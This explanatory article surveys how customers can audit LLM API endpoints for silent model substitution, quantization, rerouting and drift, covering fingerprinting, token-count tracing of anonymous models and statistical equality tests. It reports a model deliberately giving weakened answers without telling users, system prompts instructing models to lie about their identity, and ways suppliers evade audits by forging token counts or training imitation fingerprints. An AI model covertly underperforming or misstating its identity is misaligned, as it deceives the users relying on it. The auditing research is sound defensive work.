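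They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. OpenAI had none at 19 endpoints, while Fireworks had nine at 14. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure averaged about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year. The other seven suppliers, which served open-weight models, averaged about 1.1. The higher rate may surprise customers who choose an open-weight model because its published weights stay fixed, but the host can still load a different version or change the precision, software or chips.

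The method cannot distinguish between these causes, so the researchers asked some of the suppliers. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The count may also be too low, because comparing neighbouring days can miss a gradual change.

Chauvin and colleagues later watched 53 endpoints for 23 days, using only the returned text, and found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, but the endpoints and the method were different, so it doesn't show that drift has become more common. They could confirm the cause of one change from a public record. On January 29, 2026, the host Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a model with twice as many weights. Two more changes affected DeepSeek V3-0324 at other hosts. Together AI had redirected that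 model to V3.1 on January 23, and the researchers suspect that the other hosts did the same.

### Rerouting with notice

Together AI had announced the Mistral redirect, so its customers could have known about it. The company's policy is to redirect a name automatically only when the new model is a close enough upgrade. If the style of the answers would change a lot or the price would rise by more than 10%, it keeps both models available for two weeks and customers must switch themselves. In its list of redirects, Together AI describes the two Mistral models as of the "same lineage", whereas Chauvin and colleagues call the replacement "entirely different". The change might please a customer who wanted a newer Mistral model, but it would not please a researcher trying to repeat an old experiment.

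A notice can also go out of date. On September 10, 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that its V4 Flash names would temporarily lead to V4.1 Flash, and that from September 14 all requests for the larger V4 Pro would go there too, at V4.1 Flash prices. The company then dropped the plan for V4 Pro. According to a change log entry also dated September 10, V4 Pro will continue after September 14 because of user demand. Someone who read only the announcement would expect the name deepseek-v4-pro to return V4.1 Flash, and might mistake the genuine V4 Pro for an error.

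Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, sends requests on certain subjects to a different model. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. Anthropic said in its launch notice that if the classifiers flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival), it would go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and the user would be told. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch.

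The rules have changed since then and depend on how the customer reaches the model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, while flagged offensive cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. The app then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. API customers get a refusal unless they have asked for the fallback. When Anthropic updated the biology classifier on August 6, it released the new version on its own services first and on other companies' platforms later.

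Software can identify the model that replied by reading the reply's model field, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). A marker shows where the conversation switched models, but it is missing if an earlier message had already moved the conversation to Opus. The paper therefore recommends checking the usage record, which lists the models that handled the request.

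At launch, Fable 5 also had a restriction that came with no such signal. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so a tester sending ordinary prompts would have had little chance of discovering it. Critics learned of the restriction from a paragraph in the company's 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety. After protests, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

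### From a difference to a substitution

An honest supplier can thus have a whole family of output distributions under one name, one for each configuration. What a customer sees is a mixture of them:

P(y|x) = Σ_c w_c P_c(y|x)

P_c is the distribution of answers from configuration c, and w_c is the share of requests that reach it. The mixture can change even when every configuration stays the same, because the supplier may send more traffic to one group of servers on a busy day.

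In the World Cup example, the same weights answered Yes 50% of the time with one serving program and 56% with another. Suppose a supplier sends 90% of requests to the first program on Monday and 10% on Tuesday, with the rest going to the second. The share of Yes answers would rise from 50.6% to 55.4%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a tester who asked the question about 1,700 times each day would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The tester would be correct that the system's answers had changed, even though the supplier had served the right weights on both days.

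A tester therefore has to sample the genuine service at different times, from different places and through different accounts to measure how much it varies. Some statistical tests allow for this variation, but accepting a wider range of results also makes it easier for a dishonest supplier to pass. If honest hosts differ from one another as much as an 8-bit copy differs from the 16-bit original, a test that passes all the honest hosts will usually pass the 8-bit copy as well.

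The choice of prompts matters too. Suppose an auditor tests a gateway's Claude Fable 5 with biology questions and the answers match Opus. The gateway may have secretly substituted Opus, or it may have turned on Anthropic's fallback and failed to pass on the field that names the model. Sending the same questions to Anthropic with the fallback turned on would show whether Anthropic reroutes them. If it does not, and the mismatch also appears on everyday subjects, substitution by the gateway becomes much more likely.

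## Can a model be recognised from its answers?

When an endpoint's answers do not fit the advertised model, a tester can try to identify what is running instead by asking the model directly, comparing patterns in its answers with those of known models, or looking for traces that the serving software leaves in each reply. These methods often identify the model's family but are much less reliable at identifying the specific model within it.

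### Asking the model its name

A language model cannot inspect its own weights. It answers questions about its identity by predicting likely text, so it gets its name right only if its training or system prompt supplied that name. Cai and colleagues put identity questions to each of their models 500 times. The answers did not separate a model from its quantized copy, which has learned the same name, and did not reliably indicate a model's size. A supplier can also add a line to the system prompt that tells the model to claim another identity.

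A real instruction of this kind came to light in August 2026, when a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter with no developer named. *Ox Alpha is GLM*, an account by the marketing agency DEJAN of its own tests, reproduces the hidden system prompt, which told the model to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation. According to *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, by the independent researcher Yisen Xi, users tried about 300 times to get the model to name its maker and got no credible answer. DEJAN did get a credible answer once, when the model replied that it was GLM, made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

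That answer was correct. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported the company's confirmation on August 27 (Zhipu is Z.ai's former name). When Xi put the same identity questions to the released model, it called itself Z.ai's GLM, so the earlier silence came from the instruction, not the weights.

Another anonymous model, Pony Alpha, also revealed its identity. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* reports that the model called itself GLM under certain prompts in February 2026, and it turned out to be GLM-5. But Xi also mentions GLM models that called themselves Claude when people ran them locally. Someone who gets a single "I am GLM" from an unknown endpoint therefore cannot tell whether it is true.

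Models are no better at describing their other properties. GLM-5.3-Flash gave its context window as 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of the figure in OpenRouter's listing. In March 2026, an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha described itself as Chinese, with training data ending in May 2025. Creative Collaboration's *Mystery AI model Hunter Alpha may be DeepSeek V4 in disguise* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's chatbot gave the same date and that many developers took Hunter Alpha for an early DeepSeek V4. Hunter Alpha was an early version of MiMo-V2-Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi.

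### Fingerprints from one-word answers

A model's habits can identify it better than the name it gives. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. In *One Token Is Enough*, Tomáš Bruckner asked models 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o varied between 42, 37 and 57.

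Bruckner built a fingerprint from ten such requests, including a random letter, a favourite colour, a city and a coin flip. Each request went out in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, making 40 combinations. Most models answered each combination 30 times at a temperature of 1, and the most expensive ones answered 15 times. The study covered 165 models on OpenRouter in July 2026 and took about 326,000 requests. Because each answer was only a word long, collecting them all cost $34.44.

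For each combination, the share of each answer gives a distribution. Bruckner compared two models' distributions, p and q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ_i p(i) log₂(p(i)/m(i)) + ½ Σ_i q(i) log₂(q(i)/m(i))

Here m is the average of p and q. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If one model always outputs 42 and another outputs 42 half the time and 37 the other half, the divergence is about 0.31. The distance between two models is the average divergence over all the combinations.

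A model does not score 0 even against itself, because 15 or 30 answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution. When Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves and compared them, the median distance was 0.140, compared with 0.463 between different models.

Bruckner predicted that each model belonged to the same family as its nearest neighbour. This was right for 59.5% of models, against 18.4% by chance. The figure slightly understates the method's accuracy, because 17 of the models belonged to a catch-all group of unrelated developers, and only about one of those counted as correct. Without that group, the figure is about 66%. Accuracy also varied widely between families. The method found ten of the 12 GLM models and never mislabelled another model as GLM, but more than half of the models it labelled Gemini belonged to other families.

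Checking a claimed model name is easier. The tester collects a reference fingerprint from a trusted endpoint, measures how far the suspect endpoint's fingerprint is from it, and rejects the claim if the distance is above a threshold. The equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects honest endpoints as often as it accepts impostors) was 23.3% with a single combination, 10.6% with eight (about 120 queries) and 7.3% with all 40.

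A customer should expect to do worse than 7.3%. The two halves of each model's answers came from the same mix of suppliers over the same period, whereas a customer will usually compare a reseller or host with the developer's own endpoint. Within the same mix, two samples from the same model were closer than samples from two different models 97% of the time. That fell to 88% when the two samples came from different suppliers. The study also used every other model as an impostor, and most were unrelated to the one claimed, while a supplier trying to save money might well choose a smaller, related model. The method does not work for models that always reason before they answer, so Bruckner had to leave out OpenAI's o-series, among others.

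Some suppliers' versions of the same model had very different fingerprints. The distance between Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at another host, Parasail, was 0.716, well above the median for two different models. The distance between GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure and through OpenAI was 0.392. The fingerprints do not show which supplier in a pair departed from the original, or why.

Such questions look like ordinary traffic, and a tester can reword them without limit, though Bruckner has not yet tested whether a fingerprint survives rewording. However, a supplier could train one model to imitate another's fingerprint. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) reports that models trained this way consistently got past four fingerprinting methods.

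### Tracing Ox Alpha

A library of fingerprints is of limited use for an unreleased model, because the library does not include it. Xi therefore relies mainly on traces of how the supplier has set up the service. In the four-stage protocol, the auditor first recovers the model's original listing from web archives, then looks for models with matching settings, compares how they count tokens, and finally examines their behaviour. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditor reports that the model cannot be attributed.

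Ox Alpha appeared on August 20, 2026, and Xi analysed it three days later, before Z.ai had said anything. OpenRouter's catalogue then listed 422 models, of which 48, including Ox Alpha, had a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. Six of the 48 also had Ox Alpha's output limit, and three of those six had the same reasoning settings: Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and an alias for the latest GLM model.

Xi then filtered by type of input and reports that only one entry accepted both images and video. This is weaker evidence than it seems. GLM-5.3-Flash was the first model in its series built to handle images and video and was not yet in the catalogue, so that entry was presumably Ox Alpha's own.

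The next clue came from token counts. Developers' tokenizers split text differently, and an endpoint usually reports how many input tokens it has charged for. davedean (2026), in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, had tried the same approach in February, reasoning that suppliers cannot easily hide a tokenizer and do not change it often. The reported number includes any hidden system prompt, so two endpoints with the same tokenizer can give different totals. But the difference should stay the same whatever the user writes:

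N_A(u) − N_B(u) = h_A − h_B for every prompt u

N is the reported count and h is the length of the hidden text at each endpoint. Ox Alpha's counts were always 75 higher than those of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2. After the reveal, Xi repeated four of the prompts on GLM-5.3-Flash and got the same difference:

| Prompt | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity question in Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
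| Identity question in English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long Chinese text | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Long English text | 197 | 122 | 75 |

The hidden prompt that DEJAN recovered fits this well. It is 56 words long, which would be roughly 75 tokens at the usual English ratio of about four tokens to three words.

Long prompts were essential for ruling out unrelated models. On three short questions, a model from an unrelated family, Step 3.7 Flash, also differed from Ox Alpha by exactly 75 tokens. Over the full set of 20 prompts, its difference ranged from 69 to 77 tokens. For two other unrelated models, the difference was constant or nearly constant on the short questions, so a tester who used only those questions would have accepted three wrong families along with the right one.

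A supplier can fool the token test by reporting false counts. In a simulation, Xi passed requests to a Kimi model but reported the counts that GLM-5.3 would have given, and the test accepted the model as GLM-5.3. The model still called itself Kimi when asked, but a supplier willing to forge the counts would probably also instruct the model to give the false name.

### Which clues held up

Z.ai's announcement confirmed that Ox Alpha belonged to the GLM family, as the tokenizer had indicated. The tokenizer could not separate GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3, but the settings correctly pointed to the 5.3 line. Xi had not predicted the Flash variant. The settings may have matched simply because Z.ai ran the preview much as it ran its newest product, in which case they were evidence more about the service than about the weights.

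Settings can also change between a preview and a release. An earlier anonymous model, Polaris Alpha, had a context window of 262,144 tokens, while GPT-5.1, the model behind it, officially had 400,000. Xi reports a similar change for Ox Alpha, from 1,048,576 tokens to 1,310,720. However, OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3 Flash* page still gives the original figure, so the change may not have reached every supplier.

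The knowledge boundary was misleading. Testers look for it by asking about dated events, such as the launches of other models, and noting where the answers fail. Xi's own test suggested an earlier cutoff than expected, and a separate community investigation that sent more than 600 requests took the model for the original GLM-5. A model picks up most of its knowledge in the first long phase of training, so a version that differs only in later training can look as old as its base. (KBF, the method that probes facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, compares the answers with a reference and does not try to date the model.)

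Xi lists error messages as a behavioural clue because a company's servers may word them in a particular way, but does not cite them in the evidence for Ox Alpha. The behavioural evidence was that the model handled images and video and responded to reasoning settings as a GLM service would.

Ox Alpha is the only case in which Xi ran the identification on an unknown model and could later check the result against the developer's announcement. Xi kept dated measurements but did not publish a prediction beforehand, so readers have to trust the dates. GLM was also a likely guess from the start, because Pony Alpha had been a GLM model six months earlier.

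The paper examines ten other anonymous releases whose developers are now known. Seven of the original listings matched the developer's official context window or other specifications, two differed by 0.1%, and Polaris Alpha's was a partial match. This shows that the listings were mostly accurate, but not that an auditor could have named the models from them, since many already contained hints about the answer.

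Other cases were less conclusive. Big Pickle, a model on the coding platform OpenCode Zen, had been anonymous for more than eight months when Xi wrote. Its context window of 200,000 tokens suggested GLM-5 or GLM-5.1, but Xi could not investigate further without access to token counts. Xi gave no answer for a model called Aurora because its context window of 128,000 tokens was too common to identify it.

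### Why relatives are hard to separate

Fingerprints can tell two models apart when their answers differ more than one model's answers vary under ordinary conditions. The answers of related models can differ very little. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements come from later training. The two split text identically and share most of their knowledge.

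Xi tried to tell GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.3-Flash using the eight questions from LLMmap, the program used in the shadow API audit. Each model answered each question three times. In 14 of the 16 model-question pairs, the answer changed between repeats, and neither the style of refusals nor the format distinguished the two models. The version of LLMmap that Xi used covers only models from before mid-2024, so it could not have identified either one.

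Tokenizer tests can miss a difference between models that a customer could be paying a great deal for. Raschka explains in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* that the Flash model has 320 billion weights, compared with 744 billion in GLM-5.2, and processes text in a substantially different way. The two still count tokens identically, so a tokenizer match cannot rule out a much smaller model from the same family, which is one of the cheapest substitutes available to a supplier.

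Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, also produces related models. Bruckner found that Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek V3 base, was closest to three DeepSeek models, at distances of 0.268 to 0.308. The median distance between two suppliers' versions of the same model was 0.227. If a host sold Cogito as DeepSeek, the model's distance from the reference would be only a little larger than a typical honest host's.

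Further training can also hide a model's origin. Nvidia built Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B from Llama 3.3, yet its fingerprint was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. By contrast, the fingerprint of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from that of an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion weights. This is the typical distance Bruckner measured between two halves of one model's answers. Writer may be serving that Qwen model unchanged or after light further training, but the one-word answers are not enough to tell which.

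Developers also train models on the answers of other models. A model trained this way picks up some of the original model's habits, possibly including its name, even if the two share no weights. This might explain why some GLM models called themselves Claude, though text about Claude is now so common online that ordinary training data could have had the same effect. A fingerprint similar to those of another developer's models can therefore mean shared weights or just similar training data.

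A model is much easier to recognise with access to its weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that methods for tracing a model's ancestry are less reliable when they use only its outputs, because outputs vary more from one run to the next.

### The developer and the operator

Correctly identifying a model tells the customer which developer trained it, but not which company receives their prompts, and the two may be unrelated. During Ox Alpha's preview, SiliconANGLE reported that programmers were sending the model large amounts of company code without being able to check where the code went. OpenRouter said it only routed the requests and was not the model's developer, owner or operator. Users who had worked out that the model was GLM still did not know whose servers it ran on.

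They could make a reasonable guess, because Z.ai had not yet published the weights and few other companies could have had them. According to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026), Z.ai later said it had served every request during the preview on Chinese-made chips, but nothing in the text of the replies could confirm that.

Guessing the operator from the answers became much harder once Z.ai published the weights. Two hosts that use the same weights and similar software will give much the same answers, even if they are in different countries or have different privacy rules. When Xi compared the public model on OpenRouter with the same model on Z.ai's own service, the token counts were identical on all four prompts. An error message or a network address may reveal the operator, but a reseller can remove both.

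## Can a statistical test show that two endpoints serve the same model?

A tester who has a trusted copy of the advertised model can compare an endpoint's answers with the copy's. Statistical tests can show that the two differ, often for less than a dollar, but not that they are identical. A difference may come from a hidden instruction or an unusual setting rather than different weights.

### Comparing two sets of answers

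*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison as a standard two-sample problem in statistics. The tester sends the same prompts to the trusted copy, whose answers follow a distribution P, and to the suspect endpoint, whose answers follow a distribution Q. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, and the tester rejects it if the samples differ by more than chance would explain.

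Exact matches are of little use for long answers. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so an answer of 50 tokens can take about 10²⁵⁵ forms, and two samples from the same model may have no answer in common. Gao and colleagues therefore used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two answers are:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

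Here y and y′ are independent answers from P, z and z′ are independent answers from Q, and E is the average. The first two terms measure the similarity of answers from the same source, and the last measures the similarity of answers from different sources. If P = Q, the three averages are equal and the result is 0.

Suppose a prompt allows only the answers Yes, No and Maybe. The trusted copy gives them with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the endpoint with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The simplest kernel, the identity kernel, is 1 if two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the copy match with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, two from the endpoint with probability 0.38, and one from each with probability 0.41. The squared discrepancy is 0.46 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.02, which equals the sum of the squared differences between the frequencies, 0.1² + 0² + 0.1².

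Whether 0.02 is large depends on the sample size. The observed frequencies in two samples of 50 answers from the trusted copy alone would differ by about 0.02 on this measure by chance. With samples of 1,000, they would differ by about 0.001.

A permutation test shows how large a discrepancy can arise by chance. The tester pools the answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the discrepancy, then repeats the random split and calculation many times. If the real split gives a larger discrepancy than 95% of the random ones, the tester rejects P = Q, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

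For longer answers, Gao and colleagues got the best results with a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token, so answers that start alike and then diverge still count as partly similar. But this kernel only detects differences in how often each token appears at each position. If one model answers AB or BA and another answers AA or BB, each with equal probability, both put A in each position half the time, so the Hamming discrepancy is 0 even though the models never give the same answer. The identity kernel would give a squared discrepancy of 1, but it needs far more samples when answers are long.

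### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they ran themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia text, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. (A watermark is a slight bias in word choice that lets a supplier recognise its own text later.) But the power depended heavily on the model:

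| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version | Watermarked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

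Commercial endpoints often return plain text without token boundaries, so the tester has to compare characters instead of tokens, which lowers the test's power. The test still detected every swap between models from different families, but its power to distinguish Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B was 75%.

In summer 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, covering four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. At the most expensive endpoint, one audit cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the prompts. These 2024 results are weak evidence of what the same companies serve now.

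Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but Perplexity had not necessarily swapped the model. Its answers were unusually alike, as they would be if it used a lower temperature than the tester requested. For example, three published samples for one prompt all named the same book publisher.

Passing the test did not prove that an endpoint served a model at full precision either. Together AI had disclosed that it quantized models, yet all four of its endpoints passed. The paper declares a conflict of interest because Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

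The choice of prompts also affected the outcome. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on coding problems and general instructions. A supplier that sent only coding requests to a cheaper model would pass any test that had no coding prompts.

### Ranking each answer against the reference

Asking the same question ten times could alert a supplier that someone is testing it. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* uses each question only once. The tester needs the model's weights, so the method works only for open-weight models.

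For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one answer from the endpoint and generates 100 with the reference model. The tester then scores each answer by how the reference model ranks its tokens. The most likely token at a given point has rank 1, the next most likely has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so an answer with only top-ranked tokens scores 0.

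The tester then finds the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random. If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, this share, r, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the endpoint's model picks tokens that the reference considers unlikely, the values of r will cluster near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the values are from an even spread:

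ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

Here n is the number of prompts and r_(i) is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give about 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61.

The researchers simulated suppliers that substituted anything from none to all of the answers, and averaged each test's power over that range. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the rank test averaged 0.39 to 0.64 and the MMD test 0.21 to 0.63. Each test used 100 requests, so the MMD test had 10 prompts instead of Gao and colleagues' 25. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions. For Gemma and Mistral, the rank test's average power was 0.05, the same as its false-alarm rate.

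Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were much easier to detect, with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90. The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

At one commercial endpoint, the MMD test flagged Mistral 7B in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19%. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once the researchers put the space back, the MMD test flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

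The 100 paid requests cost little, but the tester also has to generate 10,000 reference answers. The researchers did this on a single graphics card for models of up to 11 billion weights. They have not tested the method against a supplier that knows how it works and uses the genuine model for prompts likely to expose a substitution.

### Tracking probabilities instead of text

Where an endpoint returns log-probabilities, a single token can be enough. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, which found the 37 suspected changes in commercial endpoints, compares average log-probabilities from two periods or two endpoints:

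S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two samples, and n is the number of different tokens in the returned lists. If a token is missing from one list, the method assigns it the lowest value in that list. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. They compared the log-probability method with Gao and colleagues' MMD test, using ten requests per sample. The probability that a randomly chosen altered model scored higher than an unaltered one was 0.915 with log-probabilities and 0.670 with the MMD test, where 0.5 would be guessing. The log-probability method reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of the weights, whereas the MMD test required half of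 them to be removed. The log-probability method could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes the model far less, was difficult to detect with any method.

Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. But the method needs log-probabilities, which only 164 of the 710 endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned. Suppliers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface.

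This sensitivity is useful for comparing an endpoint with its own past, but less so for comparing two suppliers, whose chips and software may differ.

Chauvin and colleagues, a team that includes the same researchers, later achieved similar sensitivity using only text, by sending their near-tie prompts at the lowest possible temperature. If the top two tokens have equal scores and a change to the model raises one score by 0.01, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99.99% at a temperature of 0.001.

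To find such prompts, the team sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial endpoints it tested. The team tried the method on 131 endpoints. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only test.

### Which tool does the model choose?

A supplier that adds its own system prompt changes the distribution of answers but not the weights. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this makes the tests that compare text wrongly report a different model. They took five small models and added one of three system messages: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. The MMD test flagged 10 of the 15 combinations and the rank test flagged eight. With only the single space added, the MMD test flagged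 three of the five models.

Strictly speaking, the tests were right that P no longer equalled Q, but the weights had not changed.

AgentProv tests which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes. Each of its 20 scenarios gives the model several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email, and a request that favours none of them. Models have different preferences, which Wang and colleagues trace to the models' training. The tester runs each scenario 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools, and uses the identity kernel to compare each tool's share of the choices, as in the Yes, No and Maybe example.

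The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. With an added system message, it flagged one of the 15 combinations. That is much better than the text tests did, but it comes from only five models, all with fewer than 2 billion weights.

An audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than $1. It works even if the endpoint returns only the tool call. The tester can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference, so the method also works for closed models. It distinguished the two models in all 36 pairings of nine OpenAI models and detected no difference between OpenAI's endpoints and OpenRouter's versions of the same models.

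The tests disagreed more on nine open-weight endpoints run by other companies. The MMD test flagged eight of them, the rank test seven and AgentProv two. Token counts suggested that five of the nine were adding hidden text, and AgentProv passed four of those five. This fits the idea that the text tests were reacting to system prompts, but AgentProv may also have missed real changes, since nobody outside the companies knows what the endpoints were running. It passed a Qwen3-8B endpoint that failed both text tests but showed no sign of hidden text.

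AgentProv is also weak against partial substitution. It detected the substitution when GPT-4o mini answered 60% of the requests meant for GPT-4o, but not when it answered 50%. Evading the test by copying a model's preferences is harder. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's choices, and it passed the test on the scenarios used in training but failed on 12 new ones.

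### Allowing for many honest settings

Instead of looking for a behaviour that honest settings leave alone, a tester can build those settings into the null hypothesis. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, do this with a composite null, which counts many configurations of the genuine model as honest:

H0: Q = P_c for some configuration c in C

The set C contains 16 to 19 configurations, depending on the model and the type of request. They cover different temperatures, penalties for repeating words, a default system prompt and weights at lower precision. An endpoint is honest under this definition if it matches any configuration in C.

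An honest setting usually shifts all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that look strange for the genuine model. API-TAIL is designed to ignore the overall shift and count the strange answers. The tester needs the model's weights but only one text answer per prompt, and runs each answer through the model to calculate a score:

z = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²)

For each token, s_t is the surprisal, the negative logarithm of the token's probability. H_t is the model's average surprisal at that point, and σ_t² is the variance of the surprisal. Suppose that at every step the model picks a common token with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. A 100-token answer contains 10 rare tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 3. An answer with 20 rare tokens therefore has a z of 10/3, or about 3.3.

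The calculation depends on the temperature, which the supplier may have changed. API-TAIL tries 151 temperatures between 0.3 and 1.8 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the z scores closest to 0. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. For each configuration in C, the tester simulates honest audits and finds the count that 95% of them do not exceed. The threshold is the largest of these counts. In the main experiments, it was between five and eight answers out of 200.

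Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B that they considered honest. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each endpoint. They chose the endpoints using the suppliers' documentation and a short check of the temperature setting, so they did not know for certain which weights were running. If one of the suppliers was cheating, the low rate at its endpoint means the test failed to detect it.

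The researchers then simulated a supplier that used another model for 10% of its answers. With 200 requests, the power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 cases they tried. It was at least 89% in all six cases involving Gemma. The results for Qwen3.8-27B varied much more:

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
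| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside supplier | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The previous version of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. On long answers, the test's power was 69% when the text came from one supplier and 0% when it came from the developer's platform. Even with 400 requests and a substitution rate of 25%, power reached only 7% for text from the developer's platform. Both suppliers offered the same model, so how a substitute is served can determine whether the test detects it.

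With thresholds set to allow for the same honest configurations, the MMD and rank tests had no power against 10% substitution. These comparisons used short answers, and the MMD test had only two answers per prompt from each source. In a separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt, the number Gao and colleagues had used, power was also zero, even against 25% substitution.

The main reason is that a threshold loose enough to accept an honest provider at any temperature also accepts a small amount of substitution. Without its temperature adjustment, API-TAIL also had no power in three of its four main experiments. The result does not show that the older tests would miss a complete replacement. Mei and colleagues also adapted those tests themselves.

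The test is cheap for anyone who can run the model. An audit cost less than $0.16 in requests and took two to eight minutes on one chip.

Choosing C, the set of configurations that count as honest, means deciding what the customer bought. When the researchers left penalties for repeated words out of C, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. They also included 4-bit weights in C, and endpoints that openly served 4-bit models almost always passed on short answers. A customer who paid for 16-bit weights would need a narrower set that excludes 4-bit weights.

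### Why a pass does not prove equality

A test of P = Q can fail to find a difference because it is too weak. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B passed 92% of the time, and the original passed about 95%. A pass therefore gives a customer almost no evidence that the endpoint is running the original rather than the 8-bit version. A tester who wanted an endpoint to pass could also weaken the test by asking fewer questions.

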